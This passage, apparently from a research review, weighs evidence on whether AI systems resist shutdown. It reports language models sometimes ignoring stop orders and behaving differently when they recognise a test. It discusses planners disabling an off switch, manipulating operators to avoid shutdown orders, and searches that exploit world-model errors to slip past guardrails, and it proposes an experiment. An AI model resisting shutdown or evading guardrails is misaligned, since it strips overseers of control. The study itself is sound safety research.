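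Compliance also depended on how the order was worded. In the developer conversations, the models failed to comply with 2.7% of plain orders to stop but only 0.3% of messages saying that the requesting team had cancelled the task. With the signature check available, cancellation messages had the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three settings. A warning that the model had used 95% of its token budget, followed by an order to stop, had the highest rate on SWE-bench. One model took this message as a reason to finish quickly.

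### What the language-model results show about planners

The low rate for cancelled tasks suggests one way language models may differ from a planner with a fixed cost. A language model gets its task from the conversation, so a message that cancels the task can also remove its reason to continue. The fetching robot's cost function would still assign a cost of 10 to a missing item after the team had cancelled the request, so the robot would still have an incentive to avoid shutdown unless its operators also changed that cost.

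The timing of resistance doesn't fit the theory of stakes well either. A planner that has done most of the work usually has more to lose from being stopped, because finishing takes little further effort. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% early in a session to 1.2% near the end. But on Terminal-Bench 2 it peaked in the middle, and in the developer conversations it barely changed. For Qwen on Terminal-Bench 2, it fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because the model raised fewer doubts about the order.

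These results fit LeCun's view that language-model training is a soft constraint, since the models obeyed most stop orders but ignored a few. They don't show that his guardrails would do better, because each test begins after the order has arrived. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would pass if it manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown.

Their tests are also limited to goals that appear in the conversation, so they provide little evidence about any goals a model may have acquired in training. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. External judges found the developer conversations harder to identify as tests than the benchmark tasks, so failures in those conversations are somewhat stronger evidence about ordinary use.

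### What world-model planners can do

The planners closest to LeCun's proposal learn a world model from recorded images and actions, then search for actions that lead to a goal image. V-JEPA 2, from 2025, and LeWorldModel, which LeCun co-developed in 2026, support this kind of planning. A common test is PushT, in which the planner pushes a T-shaped block into position.

LeWorldModel does this well over short distances. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 98% success when the model plans 25 steps ahead, the length used in training, but 53% at 50 steps. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) reports 90% success before further training and about 94% afterwards. Before that training, the planner succeeded in 80% of trials where the block started in a place that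 was rare in the training data, and in 100% where it started in a common one.

This matters for shutdown because stop orders and attempts to block them may be rare in a robot's training data. Better prediction in general wouldn't necessarily help, because Cheung and He found that next-step prediction error had almost no correlation with planning success after the first round of further training.

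LeWorldModel may also fail to represent a switch. Strohm and colleagues built a task in which a robot had to push one of several small objects into a marked zone or, in the easiest version, just move there itself. LeWorldModel succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials. Its internal representation had lost the positions of the robot and the objects, because their movements changed so little of the image that the model could predict well without tracking them.

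Strohm and colleagues fixed much of this by also training the model to identify which action led from one image to the next. The success rate rose to 35% overall and 99% on the easiest version. It was 16% when the robot had to steer the object and still zero on the hardest version.

A stop switch is usually small and seldom moves, so a planner like this might leave it alone only because its world model doesn't represent it. The repair that made the planner better at ordinary tasks could also add the switch to its world model.

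Hierarchical planning allows longer tasks. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested H-JEPA, a hierarchical planner that LeCun also co-developed, against a version with a different search method. H-JEPA repeatedly adjusts a plan to lower its predicted cost. CriticJEPA generates plans that resemble recorded behaviour, refines them briefly, and uses the same world model to choose among them.

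| Task | Steps allowed | H-JEPA | CriticJEPA, five refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk a four-legged robot through a maze | 350 | 67.6% | 89.1% |
| Cross several rooms through narrow doorways | 210 | 96.0% | 100% |
| Push a T-shaped block (two levels of planning) | 90 | 43.3% | 57.3% |
| Move a cube with a robot arm (two levels of planning) | 30 | 49.3% | 92.0% |

The step limit applies to the whole task, during which the planner replans many times. Success at crossing rooms suggests that these planners can take a detour when the direct route is blocked. They might therefore be able to plan to drive over a floor tile that disables a stop signal, if their world model had learned what the tile does. To plan to mislead an operator, they would need a world model that predicts people's beliefs, which is far beyond anything these tasks require.

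H-JEPA's search is unreliable even on familiar tasks. In three runs on the same 50 maze tasks, it solved 68%, 80% and 68% of them, but it solved 92% in at least one run. So if a planner doesn't disable its off switch in one run, its search may by chance have missed a way to do it.

More searching can also make the planner's predictions worse. In the maze, the predicted distance from the goal kept falling over 90 rounds of adjustment, but the robot's actual distance stopped improving after about 30, and the gap between the two nearly doubled. The search was finding plans that looked good because the world model was wrong about them. The same kind of error could make a plan appear to satisfy a guardrail, so LeCun's filter would need reliable predictions for the unusual plans that a long search finds.

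CriticJEPA reduces this problem because its plans stay close to recorded behaviour. This might also protect the off switch, since the planner would seldom produce a plan to disable it if no robot in the training data had done so. But the protection would come from the training data, not the cost function, and could disappear if the data included maintenance work on the switch.

### A test that would decide between the positions

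None of the planning tasks above includes a stop order, so their results can't show whether a learned planner would act on the same arithmetic as the fetching robot. Researchers could test this by adding a large coloured light to one of the mazes as a signal for the robot to stand still. Driving over one tile would prevent the light from coming on, and driving over another would turn it on. As before, the penalty would be 10 for failing to reach the goal and 1 for using either tile.

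The planner should first face an order that is certain to come unless it uses the blocking tile. LeWorldModel predicts a single next state for each action, so it can't properly represent a 20% chance of an order. A planner that predicts several possible futures could then face the uncertain version. With costs fixed in this way, the theory predicts these thresholds:

| What researchers vary | Order certain to come | Order with a 0.2 chance |
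|---|---|---|
| Charge for running on | Blocks above 1 | Blocks above 5 |
| Cost of blocking, with a charge of 100 | Blocks below 10 | Blocks below 2 |
| Reward for obeying, with a charge of 100 | Blocks below 9 | Blocks below 5, triggers the order above 11.25 |

The thresholds assume that the robot expects to reach the goal if nobody stops it. If it predicts a 70% chance of success, what it stands to lose by being stopped falls from 10 to 7. With a 0.2 chance of an order, it should then block only when blocking would lose it less than 1.4. Researchers would therefore have to calculate each threshold from the planner's own predictions, which may be too optimistic.

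Researchers could test the horizon by making the light come on late in the run, varying how far ahead the planner looks, and checking whether a higher planning level or a trained critic makes it use the blocking tile earlier. The critic needs to be used carefully, because Destrade and colleagues' method for training their representation is biased in random environments. It gives extra weight to the better outcomes in the training data, so the critic could underestimate how much an occasional stop would hurt the planner's results.

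A planner that doesn't block the order may have no incentive to do so, or it may not have found the tile. To find out which, researchers could check whether its internal representation records the light and the tiles, then give it two ready-made plans, one that blocks the order and one that doesn't. If it assigns the blocking plan a lower cost, it has the incentive even if its own search never finds that plan. Liu and colleagues found that their world model was better at comparing recorded plans than plans from its own long search, though it still picked the best of eight only 27% of the time.

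The experiment would need many runs. Cheung and He found that the success rates of unchanged models varied by up to 26 percentage points between evaluations. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 7 points with 50 trials and 2.5 points with 400.

If the planner's choices change near the predicted thresholds, a penalty for continuing to run after the order gives a learned planner a reason to block the order. LeCun could reply that designers should penalize blocking as well. To test that reply, one team could write the guardrails, and a second could then add ways of avoiding the order that the first hadn't seen, such as a screen to hide behind or a faster route past the light. Both teams would repeat the exercise with better world models and longer searches.

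LeCun's position would gain support if the same guardrails kept blocking new routes as the planner improved. If better planners kept finding routes that the guardrails didn't cover, his critics would have the stronger case, even if the designers could fix each failure afterwards.
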